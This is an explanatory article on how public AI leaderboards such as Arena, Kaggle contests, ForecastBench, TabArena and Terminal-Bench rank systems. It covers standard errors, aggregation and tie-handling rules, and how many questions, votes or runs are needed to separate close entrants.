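# Ranking rules, tie-breaking and minimum samples in public AI leaderboards

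## What a leaderboard ranks and why close ranks are uncertain

A public AI leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on some task. Companies cite a first place in their advertising, and people choosing a model often start from the top of the list. But each score comes from a limited number of trials, and a different set of trials would have given a slightly different score. When two scores are close, chance can decide which system ranks higher.

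Leaderboards differ in what they count as a trial. In a machine-learning competition, a trial is a question with a known answer. On a vote-based leaderboard, it is one person's preference between two answers, and in a forecasting tournament, it is a prediction about an event that has not happened yet.

### Competitions with a hidden test set

Most machine-learning competitions run on Kaggle, a website where contestants build systems for a set task and submit them for scoring on a test set whose answers Kaggle keeps secret. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. Kaggle randomly divides the test questions into two parts without revealing which question belongs to which part, and contestants submit answers to all of them. During the contest, the leaderboard shows only the score on one part, the public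 test set. The score on the other part, the private test set, stays hidden until the deadline and then decides the final order. The split guards against contestants who, after dozens of tries, have fitted their systems to the quirks of the public test questions.

The public and private parts can differ greatly in size. One object recognition contest used 300 public images and 9,700 private ones, while a small contest on the mood of written reviews used 50 public and 50 private ones. The AI Mathematical Olympiad, a Kaggle series in which systems solve hard competition problems, scores submissions on 50 problems, so each problem is worth two percentage points. NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, an article about the team that won the series' second contest, describes a five-hour wait for a score after each submission. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), 29 correct answers won the first contest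 and 34 won the second, and the top leaderboard score in the third was 46.

### Boards built on votes

The Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena) ranks models by visitors' votes, not by checking replies against right answers. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. When the paper *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, introduced the method to researchers, the site had collected about 240,000 votes. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

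The simplest score would be the share of votes each model wins. That share depends on the opponents, however, and a mediocre model that mostly meets weak ones would look strong. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one strength number, its rating, and predicts who wins a comparison from the difference between two ratings. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of systems A and B, then on the 400-point scale that Arena took over from chess

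P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Software uses this formula to find the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them.

Arena began with the Elo system, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the board, explains why it moved away from Elo. Chess players improve over the years, but most language models don't change after release, so the order of the votes should not matter.

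If A leads B by 10 points, the formula gives A 1/(1 + 10^(−10/400)), or about 51.4% of the votes. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. On 22 November the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, led Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, by 7 points, which corresponds to 51.0%.

### Forecasting tournaments

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on estimating the probability of future events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the design as of autumn 2025. Every two weeks a new round opened with 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generated half of them from regularly updated data, such as a question on whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The other half came from prediction markets and similar platforms. A forecast is scored only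 once the answer is known. Some answers are known within weeks, but others can take years, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The leaderboard changes nightly as answers come in.

The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

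Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25. Chance determines whether even a perfect forecaster scores 0.09 or 0.49 on any one such question.

### True scores and standard errors

The published scores on all these boards are estimates of a system's true score, which is the score it would get with unlimited samples of the same kind, whether questions, votes or forecasts. For tests made of questions, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* as a random draw from a much larger hypothetical pool, and the true score as the average over that whole pool. Besides the draw of questions, luck also affects the score because a language model may answer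 the same question differently when asked twice.

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, caused by the limited sample. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it has a short formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. A model that gets 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.05 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, it takes four times as many questions to halve the error.

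A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the published score, so this model's interval is 66% to 74%. If someone repeated the measurement 100 times with fresh questions and built an interval each time, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true score.

Suppose a second model scores 72% on 500 questions, with a standard error of 2.01 points. Miller gives the standard error of the gap between two independent scores as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(2.05² + 2.01²), or about 2.9 points. The observed gap of 2 points is smaller than that, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.6 to +7.6. Two models with the same true score would show a gap of at least 2 points, in either direction, in about 49% of such tests, so the observed order is weak evidence of which model is better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*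 (2025) classes even a gap of one standard error as very weak evidence, because noise alone exceeds it 32% of the time.

Someone who knew nothing else about the two models could still reasonably put the chance that the 72% model is truly better at about three in four. But the leaderboard ranks them 1 and 2, just as it would if the gap were 20 points.

The calculation treats the samples as independent. If both models answer the same questions, a paired test, which compares them question by question, usually gives a smaller error for the gap. Other departures from independence make the simple formula give too small an error. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, puts the same problem in several languages, and a model that fails it in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller allowed for groups of related questions, the standard error was 1.9 times as large as the simple formula gave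 on MGSM, and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, so the real ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

The same arithmetic applies to the other boards. A mathematics contestant who solves 34 of 50 problems has a standard error of 3.3 problems, so they are hard to distinguish from a rival who solves 31 or 37. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 500 unrelated events, and each does have a 70% chance, the standard error of their average Brier score is about 0.008.

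Arena, whose company was called LMArena when it published its ranking code, prints a 95% interval beside each rating. In another November 2026 reading, the top model had 1526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes and the runner-up had 1522 ± 5 on 20,779. A reader can approximate these margins by hand. Between evenly matched models, the winning share on n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and one rating point is worth about 0.144 percentage points of winning share. With 4,273 votes, the standard error is 0.76 percentage points, or 5.3 rating points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10. With 20,779 votes, the same steps give about 5. The leader's 4-point advantage is about 0.7 standard errors of the difference, which is as weak as the evidence from scores of 72% and 70% on 500 questions.

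*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise directly. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap was ordinary chance variation, but it put the copies five places apart.

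### Why some system always comes first

A system's raw rank is its place in the sorted list of published scores. Sorting always puts a system first, even if all the systems are equally good. Arena gives every model a different raw rank and separately shows the range of ranks that the uncertainty in the scores allows.

If 20 models each have a true score of 70% and each answers its own set of 500 questions, their published scores will typically differ from 70% by about 2 points. Any particular model has only about a 7% chance of scoring above 73%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is roughly three in four. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true score. One standard error here is 2.05 points, so the leader can be expected to score nearly 74%. The last model can be expected to score about 66%, which puts nearly 8 points between first and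 last even though all 20 models have the same true score.

The excess grows with the number of entrants, though ever more slowly:

| Equally good models, each truly at 70% | Expected top score on 500 questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 72.4% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| 20 | 73.8% |
| 100 | 75.1% |

If all 20 models answer the same 500 questions, part of their luck is shared, because an easy set of questions raises every score. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the leader's expected excess falls from 3.8 points to about 2.7.

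Singh and colleagues show that the expected value of the best of two or more noisy scores is strictly higher than that of a single score, as long as the scores vary at all. This happens even when no one cheats. Picking the highest score selects for good luck as well as ability, and the luck does not carry over when the winner takes a new test. The winner's score is inflated most when many systems take a short test. Real entrants are rarely all equal, though, and a system that is 10 points better than the rest will almost always come first on 500 questions.

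Kaggle contests show the effect at the deadline, when the private test set replaces the public one. Roelofs and colleagues point out that if many contestants have very similar public scores, small random differences between the two sets can reshuffle the ranks substantially, even if nobody has tuned a system to the public set. In the object-recognition contest, a system that was right 70% of the time would have had a standard error of 2.6 points on the 300 public images and less than half a point on the 9,700 private ones, so the public ranking during the contest was much less reliable than the final one.

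The organisers of a leaderboard make many decisions, most of which favour some systems over others. They choose the score that sets the order and the number of votes, questions or days a system needs before it may appear. They also decide how to compare systems that answered different questions, how small a gap counts as a tie, what breaks the tie when only one system can have the place, and how to show a rank's uncertainty. Some entrants will submit many versions and keep the luckiest, and on a voting board some will try to influence the votes. Where there is prize money, the payment rule can make a reckless forecast more profitable than an honest one. After publication, other people need enough data to check whether the order was right.

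## Choosing the score that sets the order

A leaderboard with one task can sort systems by a single number. Most leaderboards cover many tasks or many voters, so the organiser has to choose how to combine the results. The usual options are to average a system's scores, average its ranks on the separate tasks, count how often it beats the others, or take a weighted average of a few sub-scores. Different rules can produce different winners from the same results.

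### Averaging scores

*MTEB-BR* (2026) ranks 93 embedding models on Brazilian Portuguese by their plain mean score over 22 tasks. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Google's gemini-embedding-001 has the highest mean, 0.682, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B with 0.670.

A mean depends on how large each win is. Google's model scores higher on 14 of the 22 tasks, but two of them, where it leads by 0.105 and 0.123, account for nine-tenths of its total lead. Without those two, the gap between the means would shrink from 0.0115 to 0.0012. Tasks with widely spread scores affect a mean more than tasks on which most models do about equally well, whether or not the organiser thinks they matter more.

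The score a model can get by chance also varies by task category. A baseline that assigns random numbers to each text averages 0.18 across the 22 tasks. A score of 0.3 may therefore reflect real ability on one task and very little on another.

One way to put tasks on a common scale is improvability, the main measure in *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper about a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Improvability is the percentage by which a method would have to cut its error to match the best method on the same dataset. For example, a method with an error of 0.10 has an improvability of 20% if the best method's error is 0.08. A method's score is its average improvability over all the datasets, and lower is better. Unlike a rank, this score reflects how far a method is behind the best one.

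### Averaging ranks and counting wins

Using places instead of scores also removes the problem of scale. *MMTEB* (2025), the paper on the multilingual expansion of MTEB, a widely used leaderboard for embedding models, says the board orders models by Borda count, which adds up points for each model's place on each task. With ten models, first place on a task earns nine points, second place earns eight, and last place earns none. Hakari Bench, a board for search models, also sorts by Borda score unless the visitor switches to one of two kinds of mean.

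TabArena, which compares methods for predicting from tables of data, ranks them by Elo. As on Arena, the ratings now come from a Bradley–Terry fit, but each match compares two methods on one dataset, and the method with the lower error wins. The scale is set so that a random forest with default settings, an older standard method that averages many decision trees, gets 1000 points. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) counts 27 models and 51 datasets on the board. Since the margin of a win doesn't count, a method that narrowly beats a rival on 30 datasets and loses badly on the other 21 will finish ahead in a contest between the two.

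Ranking by the mean can give the opposite result from ranking by wins. evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, a tutorial for a model-comparison tool, describes how a model can have the highest average because of a few exceptional datasets, yet lose most of its direct comparisons. The mean is better for users who care about the total size of the errors, if the tasks share a meaningful scale. Users who want the method most likely to do better on the next dataset will find wins more useful.

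Borda counts, mean ranks and Bradley–Terry ratings give the same order when every system has a result on every task. On a task with m systems, the one in place r beats m − r others, which is its Borda count for that task. Its total wins equal the number of tasks times m, minus the sum of its ranks, so the system with the most wins also has the best mean rank. The Bradley–Terry fit picks ratings that make each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so when every pair of systems has met equally often, a system with more wins gets a higher rating. The equivalence does not hold on Arena, where models meet different opponents.

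Organisers of biomedical image competitions have similarly had to choose between averaging each system's scores over the test images and then ranking the averages, or ranking the systems on each image and then averaging the ranks. In *Why Rankings of Biomedical Image Analysis Competitions Should Be Interpreted with Care* (2018), Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed 150 of these competitions, comprising 549 tasks. They found that a system's rank was generally not robust to changes in the ranking scheme, the test data, or the people who marked the correct answers.

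No single ranking can show everything in the results. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) warn in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* that weighted averages and Bradley–Terry ratings can both hide large differences in a model's performance from task to task. Someone who needs a model for one kind of task should check the scores for that kind of task.

### How new entrants can reverse an order

When a leaderboard orders systems by mean rank, the order of two systems can depend on which others have entered. Suppose A and B take three tests, and A wins the first two while B wins the third. A's mean rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33, and B's is 1.67. Then C and D join, finishing well behind both on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A's mean rank rises to (1 + 1 + 4)/3, or 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B moves ahead of A even though neither system's scores have changed.

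| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 71 | 50 | 67.0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 74 | 68 | 54 | 65.3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 53 | 56.0 | – | 2.67 |
| D | 58 | 52 | 52 | 54.0 | – | 3.67 |

A is now fourth on the third test, so its mean rank rises to 2.00 and B takes the lead, although neither system's scores have changed. The Bradley–Terry order reverses too. With only A and B on the board, A has two wins out of three and leads by 120 points. With all four systems, B has seven wins out of nine, A has six, and B leads by 77 points. A still ranks first by mean score.

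These rules lack a property that voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds when the order of A and B depends only on the results of A and B. The case for using ranks anyway is weak in this example. C and D could be relevant, because when even low-scoring systems beat A on the third test, it suggests that A does that task badly. But only 4 points separate first from last on that test, while A leads B by 6 points on the first.

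The problem is worse when the entrants are related. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares 68 entries, nearly all from TabArena, which lists the default, tuned, and tuned and combined versions of a method separately. If C and D were weaker versions of B, B's developer could have put B in first place just by entering them. A milder form of the problem arises because TabArena fits all the ratings together, so adding a method can change the ratings of others whose predictions haven't changed. The paper therefore measures an improvement by subtracting the old version's rating from the new version's in the same fit, and never compares ratings from different fits.

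A board could go further and rate each newcomer separately against a frozen panel of reference systems, so that newcomers would never affect each other's scores. But the panel would go out of date, and once most new systems beat all its members, win rates would no longer distinguish those systems.

TabArena also calculates a harmonic mean rank, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/rank. In the example, A scores 1.33 and B scores 1.50 after C and D join, so A stays ahead. A would stay ahead no matter how many such systems joined, because falling from 4th to 40th on one test hardly changes the sum. The drawback is that this score strongly favors specialists. A system that finishes first once and twentieth twice scores 2.73, which beats a system that finishes third every time.

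Adding a new method can also reverse the order of two existing methods ranked by improvability. If the new method sets the best result on a dataset, every other method's gap there grows, and it grows more for methods that were already close to the best.

### Weighting tasks and judges

Each of these rules gives every task the same weight. If a benchmark contains ten classification tasks and two search tasks, a plain mean mostly reflects classification performance. MMTEB reports both a plain mean and an average weighted by task category.

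ForecastBench scores forecasters on market questions and dataset questions. Its human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who made their predictions in July 2024. By 11 August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had been resolved. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that the overall score is a straight mean of the market score and the dataset score, so the 57 questions carry the same weight as the 521. Each market question therefore counts as much as about nine dataset questions.

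That weighting can decide who wins. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index on which higher is better. Suppose forecaster X scores 76 on market questions and 62 on dataset questions, while Y scores 72 and 64. If the two question types have equal weight, X wins by 69 to 68. If every question counts equally and one in ten is a market question, Y wins by 64.8 to 63.4.

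Equal weighting also makes the total noisier. If the questions were independent and equally noisy, the standard error of the superforecasters' overall score would be about 1.7 times that of a simple average of all 578 questions, and about the same as that of a simple average of 206.

There is still a good case for not weighting every forecast equally. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they require judgment about novel, one-off events. A dataset question can ask for up to eight forecasts, while a market question takes only one. If every resolved forecast had the same weight, the overall score would mostly measure skill at predicting regularly updated statistics, and the balance would shift as more questions resolved. ForecastBench also has a preliminary board that leaves out market questions, so a system can rank differently on the two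 boards.

Votes can have weights too. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, study comparisons in which language models take the place of human voters. Some of these judges are much better than others at telling a good answer from a bad one. The researchers add a number γ for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model, so that

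P(the judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. A judge with a large γ almost always prefers the stronger model. A judge with γ near zero votes almost at random and has little effect on the ratings. The software estimates the strengths and the γ values together, with no answer key. In a panel of eight judges, the estimates ran from 0.046 to 3.511.

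They tried this on early Arena conversations with 20 models and 10 judges. GPT-4 came third, behind two Claude models, when all the judges counted equally, and first when the judges were weighted. The weighted order was also closer to the order from human votes, with a rank correlation of 0.996 against 0.970, where 1 means an identical order. But the weighted strengths of the top three models were 0.728, 0.725 and 0.701, each with a margin of about 0.21, so the differences were too small to show which was best.

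The weights measure how well each judge agrees with the ranking that the software infers from all the judges, and that ranking could be wrong. If several judges shared a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method could give them more weight.

### Voters with different preferences

A Bradley–Terry leaderboard like Arena treats all voters as if they had the same preferences and their votes differed only by chance. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, uses two imaginary populations and six models, a to f, to show what this assumption can hide.

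In population 1, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Population 2 has ten groups of equal size, each with a different ranking. Every group ranks f fourth and either a, b or c first.

In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pairing. A voting board therefore collects the same data from both and publishes the same ranking, from a down to f. Suppose people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In population 2, everyone finds their favourite. In population 1, 40% of people see only the three models they like least. Replacing c with f would give everyone in population 1 their favourite, but it would make population 2 worse off, because some people there like c best and nobody likes f best.

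The researchers borrow a condition from the theory of committee elections to decide when a minority is large enough to deserve a place. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/k of the users prefer that model to everything on the list. In population 1, the top three fail because 40% of users prefer model f to all of them, which is above the limit of a third. A ranking is stable only if its top k models pass this test for every k.

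The proposed remedy builds the list in rounds. Each sampled user compares several pairs of models, and the software chooses a small group of models that serves many users well. Each later round chooses models for the users whom the earlier choices serve badly. One version builds separate lists of 1, 2, 4 and 8 models and joins them into a ranking. Another adds one model per round.

For a list of k models, the mathematical guarantee only limits the share of dissatisfied users to roughly 16/k, so it gives no limit for a list of 16 or fewer. The evidence that the method works on short lists comes from simulation. The simulation used the top 20 models in a set of 140,000 Arena votes, with simulated users based on the separate rankings for the 20 largest categories of request. When users in the same category had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the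 top five. When tastes varied more within each category, it failed only for the top five, and when they varied most, it passed for every length of list. Both versions of the new method passed for every length of list.

Arena could not apply this method to its existing votes, because the method has to choose which pairs to show each user based on earlier answers. It also assumes that a user's preferences stay the same across requests, although someone may want a terse model for code and a chatty one for advice. A high place in the resulting ranking also doesn't mean that most people prefer the model. In population 1, f would move into the top three although 60% of people like it least. Such a ranking suits a short list of models to try, but a buyer who wants the model that most people prefer would do better with the ordinary ratings.

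Another option is to use several rankings instead of one. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fits 389 Bradley–Terry rankings and estimates the probability that each vote came from a voter with each ranking.

### How to count tied votes

On a voting board, people can also say that two answers are equally good. The software can give each model half a win, as Arena does, drop the vote, or treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. In a common version of the third method, each model's strength is a positive number. If the strengths of A and B are a and b, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions a : b : ν√(ab). The software estimates ν from the votes, and a larger ν makes ties more likely.

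Suppose A gets 400 votes, B gets 300, and 300 voters declare a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for both models gives A 55%, a lead of 35 rating points. Dropping the ties gives A 57%, a lead of 50 points. The rating model with a separate tie outcome also gives 50 points, because it estimates the ratio of A's strength to B's as 400 to 300. Half-wins pull the ratings of evenly matched models closer together, but with only two models, all three methods give the same order.

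With more than two models, the treatment of ties can change the order. Suppose P and Q each play 100 matches against the same strong opponent. P wins 10, ties 60 and loses 30, while Q wins 35, ties 5 and loses 60. If ties count as half-wins, P leads by 40% to 37.5%. If the software drops ties, Q leads by 37% to 25%, because P gets no credit for its 60 ties with a stronger model. The rating model with a tie outcome also puts P first, provided ν is the same for every pair, since its ratings depend on wins plus half the ties. Against stronger opponents, dropping ties therefore favours models that rarely tie over models that often match their opponents.

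Xu and colleagues tested how much the treatment of ties matters on real comparisons. They counted each tie as half a win, then removed all ties and fitted the ratings again. The rankings did not change on any of their three public datasets. On their own data, with 45 models and about 36,000 comparisons, two pairs of models swapped places. The average confidence interval widened from 0.185 to 0.195 because removing ties leaves fewer comparisons. The judges were language models, so the result may not carry over to human voters, who could declare ties more often or for other reasons. An organiser with the raw votes can run the same check by fitting the ratings both ways and comparing the two orders.

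## Setting a minimum number of samples

Organisers have to decide how many samples a system needs before it may appear on the board. If the minimum is low, the systems with the fewest samples tend to take the top places. Suppose a voting board has ten established models with 20,000 votes each and ten newcomers with 1,000 votes each, and all 20 are equally good. The standard error of a rating is about 11 points for the newcomers and about 2.5 for the established models, so one of the newcomers will come first about 99 times in 100, and one will come last just as often.

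### Working back from the smallest gap

One way to set the minimum is to choose the smallest gap the board should detect and calculate the sample that this takes. The organiser first fixes how often two equally good systems may appear to differ, usually 5%, which matches a 95% confidence interval. The organiser also fixes the power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The usual choice is 80%. If two systems have true scores p₁ and p₂ and answer separate sets of independent questions, each needs

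n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. The formula makes the true gap 2.8 standard errors wide. The observed gap will then exceed 1.96 standard errors, and so count as detected, four times out of five.

A board needs about 8,100 questions per system to detect the difference between true scores of 70% and 72% with 80% power. With 500 questions per system, the power is only about 11%, and the smallest gap the board could detect with 80% power is about 8 points.

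With about 4,000 questions, a 95% interval around an observed 2-point gap would just exclude zero. But the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it, so a board with that minimum would fail to detect a true 2-point difference half the time. If both systems answer the same questions and their right-or-wrong results have a correlation of 0.5, the number of questions needed for 80% power also falls to about 4,000.

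For votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points. A new model with 1,000 votes against opponents of known strength therefore has a margin of about ±22 points. The table gives the sample sizes for some other gaps, also assuming that only the new model's rating is uncertain.

| Gap to detect | Samples for the interval to just exclude zero | Samples for 80% power |
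|---|---|---|
| 70% and 75% correct | 610 questions | 1,250 questions |
| 70% and 72% correct | 4,000 questions | 8,100 questions |
| 70% and 71% correct | 16,000 questions | 32,600 questions |
| 30 rating points | 520 votes | 1,050 votes |
| 10 rating points | 4,600 votes | 9,500 votes |
| 5 rating points | 18,500 votes | 37,900 votes |

If both ratings are uncertain, each model needs twice as many votes, so a 10-point gap takes about 19,000 votes per model. Matching the two models directly takes only about 9,500 votes in total, instead of 38,000 against other opponents, because every vote measures the gap between them. Arena usually gives all public models the same chance of selection, so its top models are rarely matched against each other.

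The number of questions needed to compare two forecasters depends on how much their forecasts differ. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always predicts 70%, and the other is always 14 percentage points too high or too low, which worsens its Brier score by 0.02 on average. If both answer the same independent questions, about 330 of them are enough to detect that gap with 80% power. Detecting a gap of 0.03 takes about 220.

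### Arena's 1,000 votes

Arena adds a public model to its leaderboard once the model's rating stabilises, after "at least 1,000; typically more" votes, according to the policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. At 1,000 votes, Arena can reliably detect a gap of about 31 points between a new model and one whose rating it already knows well, or 44 points between two new models. That is enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but far too few votes to order the top of the text leaderboard, where 7 points separated the first two models on 22 November 2026.

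A stable rating can still be wrong. After 1,000 votes, a rating's standard error is about 11 points, but the next 100 votes typically move the rating by only about 3. The margin of error is therefore a better guide to a rating's accuracy than its recent movement.

Organisers also need a rule for when to stop collecting samples. If they test for a difference after each tenth of the data and stop as soon as they find one, two equally good systems will appear to differ about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Stopping at a fixed number of votes, or at a fixed margin, avoids this. Under Arena's policy, testing of a public model continues until Arena publishes the score, so a developer can't halt it when the early votes look bad.

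Arena also marks some scores "preliminary". According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced the tag on 18 September 2025 for models it had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until "enough fresh votes" arrive after release, but the policy gives no number. The tag therefore depends on when the votes came in, and readers still need the margin to judge the sample size. A model with 10,000 votes from before its release would have the tag, while one with 1,000 votes, all from after its release, would not.

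Arena has also restarted the count for a model that was already listed. It added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to several boards in June 2026, and on 12 July it recalculated the model's scores on four of them using only votes cast on or after 1 July. If a model or its users change, old votes may measure something different, but discarding them widens the margin of error again.

### ForecastBench's 50 days

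ForecastBench sets its main minimum in days. A new system joins the main board, the tournament leaderboard, 50 days after it submits its first forecasts. Bastani and colleagues explained in 2025 that reliable performance estimates require about 50 days of predictions.

The figure comes from a stability analysis in the institute's technical report. As Dominus summarises it, rankings on market questions level off at around 0.8 to 0.9, presumably a correlation with later rankings. After 50 days, about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there, compared with 25% by chance. With 40 systems, about three of the top ten would drop out.

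These numbers support the view that rankings gain little stability after 50 days, but they don't show that 50 days is enough to distinguish the best systems. A correlation over the whole field can be high just because strong systems stay above weak ones, even if the top five change order every month. An organiser who repeats the analysis should compare early ranks with ranks based only on later questions. If the later score includes the early questions, the two rankings will agree partly because they share data.

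A minimum in days also affects which questions count. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the questions resolved so far skew towards short time horizons and dataset questions. A system that forecasts the next month well could therefore rank well for a long time before its forecasts for next year count.

Systems appear earlier on the preliminary board of dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) gives the threshold as 225 resolved questions, which a system typically reaches about ten days after submitting. By the earlier calculation, 225 independent questions are about enough to detect a Brier gap of 0.03, the improvement Bastani and colleagues report between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which were released nearly two years apart. But many of the board's questions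 are not independent, because some concern share prices, which tend to rise and fall together.

### Counting effective samples

When samples are correlated, each one adds less information than an independent sample would. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give the same standard error. If the standard error is three times what the formula for independent samples gives, as Miller found on the reading test DROP, the effective sample size is a ninth of the raw count. A leaderboard that needed 8,100 independent questions would then need about 73,000 questions with that much correlation.

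Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, described the problem of correlated questions in 2024 using 15 questions as an example. Each asked whether a different country would confirm infections with one strain of mpox by the end of the year. The answers were likely to be related, because many would be yes if the virus spread and most would be no if it did not. The 15 questions therefore provide more information than one question but much less than 15 independent ones.

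Metaculus's solution is to give each question a weight and add up the weights. A question that repeats an earlier one gets a weight of 1/2, the next repeat gets 1/3, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each question gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three such questions, weighted 0.5 each, count as 1.5 questions, while 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. The standard error uses the total weight instead of the number of questions. About 60% of the questions in the 2024 tournament had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so 100 questions counted as roughly 70.

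The weights changed the ranking a great deal. One bot rose from 13th to 6th because three of its worst forecasts were about geomagnetic storms, and the weights counted these as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus admits that the weights involve judgment, and organisers who chose them after seeing the results could use them to pick the winner. For the next tournament, Metaculus planned to set the weights when each question opened.

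Even with correct weights, a very small sample can give a misleading margin of error. One bot's questions had a total weight of five. A t-test, which assumes roughly bell-shaped data but allows for small samples, gave an interval of −115 to 130 for its average score against professional forecasters. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws samples from the existing scores, gave −4 to 10. This interval is narrower because bootstrapping can't account for scores worse than those already in the sample. Metaculus found that bootstrapping is unreliable below about ten questions, so a leaderboard needs some minimum even if it reports intervals.

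If samples come in groups of equal size, a simple formula gives the effective sample:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of samples in each group and ρ is the correlation between two samples from the same group. Suppose 100 people each cast ten of a new model's 1,000 votes, and ρ is 0.1 because each person has steady tastes. The effective sample is 1,000/1.9, or about 530 votes, and the margin grows from ±22 points to ±30. A board that counts users as well as votes can see this problem early.

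### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs are a common source of correlated samples. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on command-line tasks. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so one run per task gives a noisy score. Harbor is the software that runs the benchmark, and its documentation page *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five runs of every task for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the only version then open to submissions through Harbor. The set has 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026), so a valid entry needs at least 445 runs.

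The 445 runs are not independent, because an agent will usually fail all five runs of a task that is too hard for it. The newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and five runs of each make 330. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.6, the formula above gives an effective sample of about 97. With one run per task it would be 66, and unlimited runs could not raise it above 110. Running each task five times instead of once is therefore useful, but further runs add very little.

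The size of a published margin depends on which source of variation it covers. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores with a margin for run-to-run variance, which is how much a score would change if the agent repeated the same 66 tasks. For an agent that scores 50%, with the same assumed correlation of 0.6, that margin would be about ±3.4 points. If the score is meant to estimate performance on tasks of this kind in general, the margin is about ±10 points, because a different set of 66 tasks would give a different score. For comparing two agents on the same tasks, the relevant margin is often between these two, because both agents face the same hard tasks.

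On the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 solved 33.8%. If each agent made five runs per task, the difference is about two runs out of 370. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take about 98,000 independent runs per agent.

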